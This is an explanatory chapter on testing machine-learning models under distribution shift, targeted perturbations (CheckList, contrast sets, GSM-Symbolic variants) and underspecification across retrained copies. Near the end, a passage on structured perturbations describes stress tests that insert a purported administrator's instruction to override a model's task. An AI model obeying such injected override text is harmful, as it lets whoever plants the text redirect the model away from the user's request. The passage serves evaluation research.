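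The remedy is to deliberately collect more examples from the rare group. The margin of error on IBM's error rate for darker-skinned women would have been about 20 percentage points with the 22 in IJB-A, but it was under 6 with the roughly 271 in the new collection. However, the new collection's overall average no longer describes any real population, because it depends on how many people from each group the researchers chose to include.

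### Corrupted, re-collected and relocated data

The easiest way to produce a shifted test is to corrupt images that already have labels. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) did this with ImageNet to create ImageNet-C. ImageNet-C has 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity, and developers must not train on any of the 75 combinations. An earlier version of the paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), sets out the scoring. For each type, the tester adds up a network's error rates over the five levels and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, a 2012 network. A second score, the relative corruption error, first subtracts each network's error rate on clean images, so it measures only the error that corruption adds.

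Corruption error and relative corruption error can disagree. Suppose AlexNet gets 40% of clean images and 80% of corrupted ones wrong, while a newer network gets 20% and 60% wrong. The newer network's corruption error is 60/80, or 75%, which is better than AlexNet's 100%. Its relative corruption error is (60 − 20)/(80 − 40), or 100%, the same as AlexNet's, because corruption adds 40 percentage points to both networks' error rates. Hendrycks and Dietterich found roughly this pattern, with relative robustness hardly changing between AlexNet and the much more accurate ResNet networks that followed it.

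Corrupting an image changes one known thing and keeps the correct label, but the noise a program adds may not resemble what happens to real photographs. Testers can instead take or gather new photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set by following the original collection procedure as closely as they could. Models lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the new set but kept nearly the same ranking, which suggests that years of competition on the old set had not simply rewarded models for fitting it.

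The drop itself was harder to interpret, since nobody had meant to change anything. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of it to a selection effect. Recht and colleagues had matched new images to old ones by how many annotators recognised the labelled object. With few annotators per image, some images get a high count by luck, so the new images were harder than their counts suggested. After correction for this effect, about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

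To build the ObjectNet test set, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid people to photograph household objects in their own homes. The instructions varied the object's rotation, the background and the camera's viewpoint, so a chair might lie on its side on a bed. On the object types that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, the models of the time scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than they did on ImageNet.

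WILDS tests models under changes that occur in practice. Koh and colleagues worked with specialists in each field to assemble ten data sets, then trained standard models on them. The table shows four of the results.

| What changes | Task and measure | Familiar conditions | New conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Finding tumours in tissue, accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Wildlife camera | Naming the animal, F1 averaged over species | 47.0 | 31.0 |
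| Year and world region | Land use from satellite images, accuracy in the worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Software project | Completing class and method names in code, accuracy | 75.4% | 67.9% |

A lower score under new conditions could mean that the new examples are harder. For the satellite images, Koh and colleagues checked this by replacing half the training data with images from the later period and keeping the test set the same. The retrained model scored the 48.6% shown in the table, so the later images were learnable and the drop came from training on older data.

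WILDS includes a data set only if the shift caused a substantial drop in performance, so it cannot show how often a change of conditions does harm. It leaves out several shifts that caused no such drop, including changes of place and time in driving footage and changes of product category in reviews. The tumour test is also limited because its images come from a single new hospital. Thousands of tissue images make the score for that hospital precise, but they provide a sample of only one hospital for estimating how the model will do at hospitals in general.

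Later models do far better on the older tests. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored 72.3% on ObjectNet in 2021, and Google's CoCa reached 82.7% in 2022. Both did so without training on ImageNet's examples. The leading general-purpose models of 2026 very probably do even better, though their makers rarely publish scores on these sets. Researchers still use the real-world shifts. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025), for example, used the camera and satellite data to test ways of training CLIP models further.

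### Accuracy on the line

Shifted tests cost money, and some evidence suggests that they are unnecessary. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, plotted the held-out accuracy of many models against their accuracy on shifted data. On variants of ImageNet, on the WILDS satellite images and on the wildlife cameras, the points fell close to a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ m × Φ⁻¹(held-out accuracy) + c.

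Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and m and c are constants for each shift. The linear relationship held across model designs, amounts of training data and training times. If it always held, a developer could pick the model with the best held-out score and expect it to be the best after the shift too.

This is a good argument about ranking models. It is less useful for judging whether any of them is good enough to use, because nobody knows m and c for a new hospital until someone has tested several models there. The line also describes averages, so a model on it may still fail badly on one slice.

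The line has exceptions too. Miller and colleagues found a weaker relation for the WILDS hospital data and for some kinds of artificial noise. In the WILDS experiments, even repeated training runs of the same model varied widely at the new hospital, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. Koh and colleagues cite evidence that a model can resist image corruptions and still do badly on re-collected images, so a good result on one shift may not carry over to another.

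CLIP is the most striking exception. Its best version scored 76.2% on ImageNet, the same as a ResNet trained conventionally on ImageNet, but on ObjectNet CLIP scored 72.3% and the ResNet 32.6%. The comparison is not quite a fair test of the line, because ImageNet was not a sample of CLIP's training data, so CLIP's 76.2% was not strictly a held-out score. The same difficulty applies to most current models. When a developer trains on a large part of the web and does not publish the data, outsiders often cannot tell what P is, or whether a given test is shifted at all.

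In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) found cases where models with better held-out scores did worse after the shift. They argue that earlier studies missed this pattern partly because they compared models that had learned similar features. The pattern makes sense if a model gains its last few points of held-out accuracy from a cue that works only in the training hospital, because choosing the best held-out score would then favour the model that relies on the cue most. The redundancy argument is thus strongest when the models are similar and the shift has already been measured, but testers need it least in that case.

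### Who chooses the groups and the shifts

Every test described so far depends on someone's decision about which differences matter, and that person usually works for the developer or in a research laboratory. In *Measuring and signing fairness as performance under multiple stakeholder distributions*, Lopez-Paz, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022) want more people to take part in that decision. They suggest asking of every fairness claim, "Fair under what examples, and collected by whom?"

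Their main example is COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict whether a defendant would reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The developer replied that the tool satisfied a different mathematical definition of fairness. Lopez-Paz and colleagues complain that both sides argued about formulas and hardly discussed the data, which came from one county in Florida. A tool that satisfies one of these formulas in that county could violate it in another state.

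The researchers propose that activists, journalists, expert witnesses and the developer's own ethics team each collect examples that reflect their interests and set a passing score. A system counts as fair with respect to a collection of tests if it passes all of them. Some testers would keep their examples secret so that the developer could not train on them, although this would also give the developer less information for fixing the mistakes. The researchers refuse to combine the results into one score because they think that would cut short the discussion between people who want different things.

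Requiring a model to pass every test raises the sampling problem again. A model that is truly 95% accurate will fail a 40-example test with a 90% pass mark about 5% of the time by chance. If 20 groups each bring such a test, the model has a 63% chance of failing at least one. Small tests still make sense for errors that are unacceptable even once, and Lopez-Paz and colleagues allow single-example tests for these. They also acknowledge that outsiders often have no access to the system, as with a bank's lending model, and that someone would have to guard against fabricated tests.

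Testers can also derive tests from descriptions that a data set already contains. In *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems*, Madras and Zemel (2021) do this by choosing a yes-or-no rule about some recorded information and keeping only the test examples that satisfy it. If the tester also removes such examples from the training data, the slice becomes a distribution shift. The workshop abstract *Towards Systematic Evaluation in Machine Learning through Automated Stress Test Creation* presents the resulting collection, NOOCh, as a set of stress tests.

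NOOCh tests whether a model can tell if an object, such as a cow, appears in an ordinary photograph. Madras and Zemel tried two rules for deciding which photographs are unusual. The first uses outlines of everything in the picture to find large things that usually appear with the object, such as grass with cows. Its hard examples show a cow without grass or grass without a cow. The second compares the picture's captions with typical captions for cow pictures, so it reflects what the whole scene is about. Of 171 possible objects, they kept the 12 for which the first rule's examples raised the model's loss (a measure of error) the most, so the scores exaggerate how difficult such examples usually are.

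They then compared ordinary training with Group DRO, which tries to improve performance on the worst-performing of several labelled groups instead of average performance. They also ran both methods on Waterbirds, an older test made by pasting birds onto land or water backgrounds. The table gives the AUC on hard examples.

| Test | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.691 | 0.929 | 0.238 |
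| NOOCh, accompanying objects | 0.865 | 0.911 | 0.046 |
| NOOCh, whole scene | 0.826 | 0.849 | 0.023 |

Testing only on Waterbirds would make Group DRO look like a near-complete solution, because the labelled groups there exactly match the test's definition of a hard example. The groups in NOOCh match it less well, so Group DRO helps less. Madras and Zemel use two photographs to show how far the two NOOCh rules can diverge. Cows on pavement are unusual by the first rule but not by the second, since the picture is still about cows. A giraffe with some white cows on the grass behind it is unusual only by the second rule, and the ordinarily trained model did better on that photograph than the one trained with Group DRO.

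## Changing one thing in an input and comparing the answers

Stratified and shifted tests compare averages, and an average can stay the same while many individual answers change. Suppose a model that sorts product reviews into positive and negative gets 90 of 100 right. A tester adds a typing error to each review, and the model again gets 90 right. It may now be wrong on 10 reviews it had right before and right on the 10 it had wrong. The typing errors would then have changed 20 of the 100 answers, which the tester can see only by comparing the model's answers to the original and altered versions of each review.

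D'Amour and colleagues call this a contrastive evaluation. The tester takes a base input x and applies transformations T₁ to Tₖ, one of which can simply leave x as it is. The results form a matched set,

z = (T₁(x), T₂(x), …, Tₖ(x)),

and the tester scores each set as a group. If none of the changes should matter, the score can be the share of sets in which the model's answers disagree. If a change should push the output in one direction, as when a risk model sees the same patient with a higher blood pressure, the score can record whether the outputs come in the right order.

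Matching also makes small samples more informative. Suppose the typing errors change 11 of the model's answers from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right, so its score falls from 90% to 81%. With two unrelated sets of 100 reviews, the margin of error on this 9-point drop would be nearly 10 points, so the drop could be due to chance. With 100 matched reviews, the margin is about 7 points, because each review is compared with itself and differences in difficulty between reviews cancel out.

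### Testing without an answer key

Software engineers developed this kind of test for programs whose correct output nobody knows. They call this difficulty the oracle problem, where an oracle is a way to tell whether an output is right. In 1998, Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed a way around it called metamorphic testing. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) recounts the method's history. For example, few people know the sine of 1.234, but the sine of x always equals the sine of π − x. A tester can run a sine program on both 1.234 and π − 1.234, and if the results differ by more than rounding error, at least one of them is wrong.

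*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) defines a metamorphic relation as a relation R ⊂ Xⁿ × Yⁿ between n inputs and the n outputs that a correct program would produce. For example, replacing a word with a synonym should not change the label that a sentiment model assigns.

A single relation can generate any number of tests without human labels. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), Cho, Ruberto and Terragni used 36 relations to run about 560,000 tests on three language models. Labeling that many tests by hand would take more than 9,000 hours at one minute per label. *LLMORPH* (2026) presents a tool that automates such tests and suits developers with plenty of text but few labels.

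A violation of the relation shows that something is wrong, but not which output is at fault. A program that makes the same mistake on both inputs passes the test, as would one that returned zero for every sine.

### CheckList

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted these ideas to language models in a method called CheckList. A tester fills in a grid whose rows are areas of linguistic skill, which the researchers call capabilities. They suggest ten, including vocabulary, negation, names, the order of events, and who did what to whom. The columns are three types of test.

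A minimum functionality test is a set of simple labelled examples, like a unit test in software. For example, a sentiment model should classify "I didn't love the food" as negative. An invariance test changes something that should not matter, such as "Cuba" to "Canada" in a tweet about a flight, and checks that the answer stays the same. A directional expectation test makes a change with a predictable effect. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet addressed to an airline, for instance, should not make the predicted sentiment more positive. Invariance and directional tests are metamorphic, so Ribeiro and colleagues could run them on unlabelled airline tweets.

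Testers can generate many test sentences from one template. The pattern "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" with 5 negations, 6 verbs and 10 things yields 300 sentences, all with the same label. A language model helps to fill the lists by suggesting words for a gap, such as "enjoyed", "loved" and "regret" for "I really ___ the flight", which the tester then sorts into positive and negative.

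Ribeiro and colleagues tested three commercial sentiment services in November 2019. The table shows the percentage of cases that each service failed.

| Test | Type | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a negative phrase | Directional | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 |
| Change a place name | Invariance | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 |
| Change a person's name | Invariance | 2.4 | 15.1 | 9.1 |
| "The food is not poor." | Minimum functionality | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 |
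| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | Minimum functionality | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 |

The invariance figures exclude small changes, since a case counts as a failure only if the label changes and its probability moves by more than 0.1. These results are old, but they show how much an ordinary test can miss. Two research models that Ribeiro and colleagues also tested, BERT and RoBERTa, were right on 91.5% and 93.9% of held-out film reviews containing a negation. Both still failed many of the simple negation tests, and BERT failed 84.8% of those in the table's last row. A real review containing "not" probably has other clues to the writer's opinion, which the template removes.

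Comparing matched items can also correct a mistaken explanation of a failure. Ribeiro and colleagues gave a reading-comprehension model statements such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who is a doctor. The model wrongly picked the man 89.1% of the time. When the man was the doctor and the woman was not, it erred only 3.2% of the time. The model was mostly following the stereotype that doctors are men. The average error rate alone, about 46%, would have suggested a general difficulty with "not".

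Ribeiro and colleagues first spent about five hours with the team behind Microsoft's service to find out whether CheckList helps people test. The team thought of roughly 30 tests, had time to implement about 20, and found many new bugs in a product they had already tested extensively. The researchers then ran a controlled study in which 18 practitioners had two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. Those without guidance wrote 5.8 tests on average and found 2.2 bugs they considered worth fixing. Those with the list of capabilities wrote 10.2 tests and found 5.5 bugs, and those who also had the templates wrote 13.5 tests and found 6.2 bugs.

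With the list of capabilities and templates, practitioners wrote about twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs. Most of the gain in bugs came from the list alone. Templates raised the number of examples per test from 5 to 198 but added less than one bug per person, a difference that could be due to chance with six people in each group. Participants wrote only minimum functionality tests because time was short, so the study is good evidence for the list but provides no evidence for invariance and directional tests.

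### Edits that change the right answer

A model that ignores its input and always answers "positive" passes every invariance test, just as the program that returns zero for every sine passed its tests. Testers therefore also need to try small edits that change the correct answer.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had researchers write such edits for ten existing data sets. In a film review, for instance, they turned "all Park's effort add up to so very little" into praise for the same effort and left most of the wording alone. Formally, they consider all inputs x′ within a small distance of the original x, together with their correct answers y′:

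{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}.

A contrast set is a sample of inputs from this neighbourhood, usually with correct answers that differ from the original's. Nobody has a good formula for the distance d between two sentences, so experts judged which edits were small. The main score, contrast consistency, is the share of sets in which the model gets every member right, including the original. The table gives four results, in per cent except where marked F1, for models that were at or near the best in 2020.

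| Task | Ordinary test | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive or negative? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Is a sentence true of two photographs? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| Questions that need arithmetic on a passage (F1) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Which word does a phrase belong to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

Consistency falls as sets get larger, because one error makes the whole set fail, so the rows are not comparable with each other. The film reviews are the easiest to interpret. Each original has one edited version with the opposite label, so a model that gets exactly one of the two right has given both the same label. The model mislabeled 6.2% of ordinary reviews and 15.8% of edited ones. These rates add up to 22.0%, close to the 22.2% of pairs that contained an error. If the originals in the pairs were typical of the ordinary test, hardly any pair contained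 two errors, so the model gave both reviews the same label in roughly a fifth of the pairs.

The last row concerns sentences like "We ate spaghetti with forks", where "with forks" belongs to "ate", and "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", where "with meatballs" belongs to "spaghetti". The parser scored 95.7% on a standard test of sentence structure but got both versions right in only 17.3% of pairs. Gardner and colleagues conclude that it almost always attached the phrase based on the words before it, without using the words after "with".

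The edited examples might be harder than the originals. Gardner and colleagues checked this on four data sets by answering at least 100 pairs themselves, with nobody judging their own edits. Their accuracy on film reviews barely changed, from 94.3% to 93.9%. On questions about who or what a passage refers to, their accuracy fell from 95.2% to 88.4%, while the model's F1 score fell from 70.5 to 55.4. Harder questions therefore probably explain part of the model's drop on that data set.

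In a yes-or-no task, contrast sets miss a model that reverses its answer after every edit, because it gets the edited version right whenever it gets the original right. Invariance tests catch that model but miss one that always answers "positive", which contrast sets catch, so a tester needs both.

The edits are also slow to make. Most took one to three minutes each, or 17 to 50 hours per thousand, and those for sentence structure took about 15 minutes each. A program can easily add a typing error, but it could reverse the meaning of a review only if it could already interpret reviews.

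### School arithmetic with new names and numbers

Arithmetic is an exception, because a program can change the numbers in a problem and calculate the new answer. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) used this to study whether language models reason or repeat what they saw in training. They started from GSM8K, a popular collection of more than 8,000 school word problems that was probably in the training data. They turned 100 of the problems into templates, with conditions such as requiring a whole-number answer, and generated 50 versions of each.

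They also made harder versions with one or two extra clauses, and a set called GSM-NoOp, in which each problem contains a statement that sounds relevant but should not affect the answer. The table shows the accuracy of four of the 25 models, all since superseded.

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
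| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

When Mirzadeh and colleagues changed only the names in the problems, scores stayed near those on the originals. Changing the numbers lowered scores more. The researchers hypothesised that the models tried to replicate reasoning steps from their training data and were not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

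Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) argued in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* that chance could explain a result Mirzadeh and colleagues had found striking. A model's score had varied from one set of 100 new problems to the next, by around 15 points for Phi-3.5-mini. If a model gets 82.1% of independent problems right, its scores on sets of 100 will have a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.821 × 0.179), or 3.8 points. The best and worst of 50 such sets would typically lie about 17 points apart by chance alone.

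The drop from old to new problems was also uncertain. Ivanova and colleagues tested each model separately and found a significant difference for only 4 of the 25, one of which did better on the new problems. The other 21 may still have been affected. With only 100 original problems, the margin of error on Phi-3.5-mini's 88% is over 6 points, which is larger than its drop. When Ivanova and colleagues tested groups of models together, they found weak evidence of a real decline.

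Their test also treated the old and new problems as unrelated samples and so gave up the advantage of matching. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and kept the matching. In their statistical model,

log-odds of a right answer = β₀ + β₁ × (0 for an original, 1 for a new version) + u,

where u is the difficulty of the template that the problem comes from. The question is then whether β₁ differs from zero. It did for 8 of the 20 models, before any correction for running 20 tests, which on their own would produce about one false positive.

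A real drop still needs an explanation, and here the perturbation changed two things at once. Ivanova and colleagues noticed that the template Mirzadeh and colleagues printed as an example could not reproduce its original problem. The original has 62 toys, but the template allows only 100 to 500. Models tend to make more addition errors with larger numbers. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that the larger numbers would lower Phi-3.5-mini's score on that template by about 4.5 points, close to the model's overall drop of 5.9, but would lower a Llama model's score by only 0.8.

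Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that the numbers stay within a range that the models handle well. Gemma2-9b-it, for example, got 98.9% of its individual calculations right on the original collection and 98.3% on the new problems. But Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the new problems contain larger numbers overall. When they allowed for this, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight affected models. Their other experiments suggest that the causes differ between models. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a short program to do the calculations, which suggests that it had trouble with arithmetic. For two models, they found no better explanation than learned patterns.

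Mirzadeh and colleagues also defended their conclusion with a different measure. They argue that someone who truly understands a problem should solve every version in which only the names differ, so a model that solves the original should solve a renamed version with probability 1. For Gemma2-9b, the probability was lower. This is a proper matched-set score, and it answers the complaint about averages better than their original analysis did. It still can't distinguish a model that doesn't reason from one that reasons and sometimes slips. Telling them apart requires repeated attempts at the same problem.

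### When the alteration is at fault

The irrelevant statements produced the largest drops, and Ivanova and colleagues found these drops significant for all 25 models. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, because the kiwis' size doesn't affect the count, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five smaller ones and answered 185.

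Other items are less clear. One asks how much more 10 loaves cost than 10 muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer ignores the donation, but a reader could reasonably wonder why the question mentions it. If a perturbation changes the right answer or makes it debatable, an invariance test may record a failure when the model made no mistake.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, shows how much the result can depend on whether the added statements are truly irrelevant. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their problems with irrelevant statements, so the post used 945 new ones written by Claude Opus 4.6. On these, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 itself showed a drop in accuracy similar to the original one. GPT-5.5 then audited the statements and judged only 117 of the 945 truly irrelevant. One rejected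 statement said that three of a player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which affects a points total. On the remaining 117 problems, the drop was between 0 and 2 percentage points for every model, and none was distinguishable from zero.

GPT-4o was in the original study, where it lost about 32 points, so newer and better models are not the whole explanation. The result has weaknesses too. With 117 problems, a real drop of three or four points could go unnoticed. A language model chose which statements to keep, and it may have kept those that are easiest for language models to ignore. A second auditor would have kept 36% of the statements instead of 12%, so the two often disagreed about what counts as irrelevant. Still, the drop was statistically indistinguishable from zero under either audit.

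The leading models of late 2026 are newer than Claude Opus 4.6 and very probably handle clear versions of these problems almost perfectly, though published scores on this exact test are hard to find. A single answer key cannot determine how models should treat an ambiguous detail.

Validity checks can catch many bad items before anyone scores a model. For the main GSM-Symbolic problems, Mirzadeh and colleagues reviewed 10 random versions of each template by hand and rechecked any problem that fewer than two models had solved. Having people answer the items, as Gardner and colleagues did, is a stronger check because it shows whether an edit has made an item harder or confusing, as well as whether its label is right.

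An item can also have a clear answer but be unnatural. CheckList includes items such as "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No.", and the commercial services failed 81.6% to 96.8% of them. These failures are real, but few airline customers write like that, so they matter much less than a failure on "The food is not poor."

### Raising the pressure by degrees

Most of these tests apply a change at only one strength, so they cannot show how much of it a model tolerates. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) applied changes at five strengths to the 100 original problems behind GSM-Symbolic. Six families of changes preserve the answer, ranging from paraphrases and typing noise to added instructions that conflict with the task. A seventh makes the problem unanswerable, and the model should say that it is.

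A language model wrote 5,673 candidates. Automatic checks then tested whether the candidates kept the original numbers, whether the new text still implied the old, and whether added material was irrelevant. The checks accepted 4,473 candidates as tests and rejected the other 21%. For most families, a measure of how many characters had changed set the level, so a paraphrase meant for level 3 counted as level 2 if it turned out milder.

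Golsefid defines a model's collapse point as the lowest level k at which its accuracy falls below 80% of its own accuracy on the unaltered problems:

min {k : acc(Lₖ) < 0.8 × acc(L₀)}.

The four models scored 98%, 94%, 89% and 72% on the unaltered problems, in the order of the table.

| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | none | none | none | none |
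| Formatting | none | none | none | none |
| Typing noise | none | none | none | level 2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | none | none | level 1 | none |
| Extra background | none | none | level 3 | none |
| Conflicting instructions | level 5 | level 5 | level 2 | level 4 |

The two weaker models broke down under different kinds of changes. GPT-4o mini did better than Phi-4-mini on unaltered problems, but irrelevant sentences hurt its performance and hardly affected Phi-4-mini's. A single robustness score would hide this difference. The exact levels are less certain because each combination of family and level has only about 130 tests on average, many of them versions of the same problem.

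All four models did badly on problems with an impossible premise. The three larger ones noticed the impossibility in only 7% to 8% of cases and otherwise calculated an answer, although all four caught missing information at least 92% of the time. GPT-4o mini, one of the models tested, graded these responses, and Golsefid recommends checking a sample against human judgments.

The results on conflicting instructions depend on a judgment about what the model should do. At the highest level, the added text can be a purported administrator's instruction to override the task. Golsefid counts only the original answer as correct. That rule is right if the added text comes from an attacker, but if the user has the authority to change the task, following the new instruction is not an error.

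## Why models with equal scores fail differently

GPT-4o mini and Phi-4-mini broke down under different changes, which is unsurprising because two companies built them from different data. But two models can fail differently even when one team trains them with the same program on the same data and they get the same held-out score. D'Amour and colleagues call this problem underspecification.

### Many models with one score

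A training procedure searches a large set F of possible models for one with a low error. Write R(f), as before, for the expected error of model f on the training source, and Rₘᵢₙ for the lowest error that any model in F achieves. The models that are practically as good as the best one form the set

F* = {f ∈ F : R(f) ≤ Rₘᵢₙ + ε},

where ε is a difference too small to matter, say a tenth of a percentage point. A good held-out score tells a developer that a model belongs to F*, but it gives no reason to prefer one member to another. The procedure is underspecified if it can return members of F* that behave differently on other inputs. Which one the developer gets may then depend on details that nobody chose for a reason, such as the order in which the program read the examples.

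D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, describe the problem less formally, as a gap between the requirements developers have in mind and those their procedure enforces. In the 2022 version of the original paper, D'Amour and colleagues count validation as part of the procedure, so a developer can narrow the gap by adding checks as well as by changing the training.

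The clearest example is a model of an epidemic with only two adjustable numbers. Let s be the share of the population still susceptible and i the share infected. Then

ds/dt = −βsi and di/dt = βsi − i/D,

where β is the number of people an infected person would infect per day if everyone were susceptible, and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic s is close to 1, so di/dt is close to (β − 1/D) × i. Infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and early case counts reveal only this difference.

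Suppose the observed growth rate is 0.2 a day, so that infections double about every three and a half days. Both β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.4 with D = 5 fit this rate, because 0.3 − 1/10 and 0.4 − 1/5 both equal 0.2. Even when 1% of the population is infected, the two growth rates have fallen only to about 0.196 and 0.192, a difference that would be hard to detect in noisy case counts.

To find the peak, divide the second equation by the first, which gives di/ds = −1 + 1/(βDs). Starting from s = 1 with almost nobody infected, the solution is i = 1 − s + ln(s)/(βD). Infections stop rising when βsi = i/D, that is, when s = 1/(βD). Putting this value into the solution gives

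peak share infected = 1 − (1 + ln(βD)) / (βD).

For the first pair, βD = 3, so the peak is 1 − 2.099/3, or about 30% of the population infected at once. For the second pair, βD = 2, so the peak is 1 − 1.693/2, or about 15%. Both pairs fit the early data, but a hospital planner would need twice as many beds for the first as for the second.

When D'Amour and colleagues fitted this model to early infections, the predicted course of the epidemic depended on the fitting program's starting values. More case counts from the same early weeks would hardly help. Doctors could resolve the ambiguity by measuring how long patients stay infectious. That fixes D, and the growth rate then determines β.

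### When the best model is itself at fault

Other failures, which D'Amour and colleagues call structural, occur when even the model with the best possible held-out score relies on a misleading feature. The chest drains in the pneumothorax X-rays are a plausible example. A drain is easier to see than a small collapse of the lung, so a model gains held-out accuracy by detecting drains. A developer who wants a model that doesn't rely on them must accept a lower held-out score or change the data.

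Suppose that every pneumothorax X-ray in the data showed both a clearly visible collapse and a chest drain, and that no other X-ray showed either. A model that relied on the collapse and a model that relied on the drain would both score 100%, but only the second would fail on untreated patients, who have no drain. The developer could have the better model without losing any held-out accuracy, but the procedure does not favor it over the other.

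Retraining can help to tell the two situations apart, since a structural failure should appear in every retrained copy of a model. If copies with equal scores behave differently, the training procedure is underspecified. But if they all fail alike, the cause may still not be structural, because the procedure may be so biased towards one kind of model that it never returns the better members of F*.

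### Changing only the seed

The random seed is the number that starts a computer's random-number generator. In neural network training, it usually determines the initial values of the network's adjustable numbers and the order of the examples. Slightly changing just one of those initial values can alter the network's predictions almost as much as changing the seed. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) multiplied a single adjustable number by 1.001 before training. With the same seed, networks trained with and without this change disagreed on an average of 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks trained with different seeds.

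D'Amour and colleagues used the seed to draw a sample of models from F*. Their experiments mostly follow the same steps:

1. Train many copies of a model and change only the seed.
2. Score each copy on held-out data and confirm that the scores are practically equal.
3. Run the same stress tests on every copy.
4. Check whether the stress-test scores vary more than the held-out scores, whether the held-out score or another stress test predicts which copies do badly, and whether the copies differ systematically instead of making scattered errors.

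They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. They also repeated only the fine-tuning (further training for a specific task) of BiT, a larger model already trained on 300 million images. The table shows the copies' average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets. The corrupted images are from the most severe level of ImageNet-C.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
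|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

ResNet-50's scores had a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points on pixelated images, compared with 0.1 on ordinary images. At 2.4 points, the best and worst of 50 copies would typically differ by about 11 percentage points. The random choice of test images cannot explain this gap, because the margin of error from 50,000 images is far smaller. A copy that did well on one corruption could do badly on another. D'Amour and Heller write that scores on some tests varied by "orders of magnitude more" than ordinary scores. This overstates the difference for ResNet-50, whose standard deviation was 24 times as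 large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and between 2 and 8 times as large on the other tests.

The medical experiments used more realistic changes. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease scored similarly on pictures from familiar cameras, but their scores varied more on a type of camera that was absent from training. D'Amour and colleagues also compared the calibration of two copies, which is how well a model's stated probabilities match the actual frequency of disease. The two copies' calibration was nearly identical on each familiar camera but clearly different on the new one. This is good evidence of a systematic difference, because scattered errors would not shift the probabilities consistently.

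Ten copies of a model for skin conditions had similar overall accuracy, but their accuracy on individual skin types varied more. This result is weaker because some skin types had few images, so part of the variation was sampling noise, and because trained laypeople estimated the skin types from photographs and may have made mistakes.

D'Amour and colleagues trained the language model BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times, which gave 100 models with similar accuracy on the ordinary task. They measured how closely each model's treatment of men and women in sentences about an occupation followed the real share of women in that occupation. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore not have known how heavily the chosen model relied on gender stereotypes.

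Two further experiments used patient data. In one, models that predict acute kidney injury differed in how much they relied on the patient's physiology versus hospital routine. In the other, models that predict a trait from a person's genes did about equally well on people like those in the training data, but their scores varied more on other populations. The researchers made these genetic models differ by choosing arbitrarily among markers that people tend to inherit together, so underspecification can occur without a neural network or a random seed.

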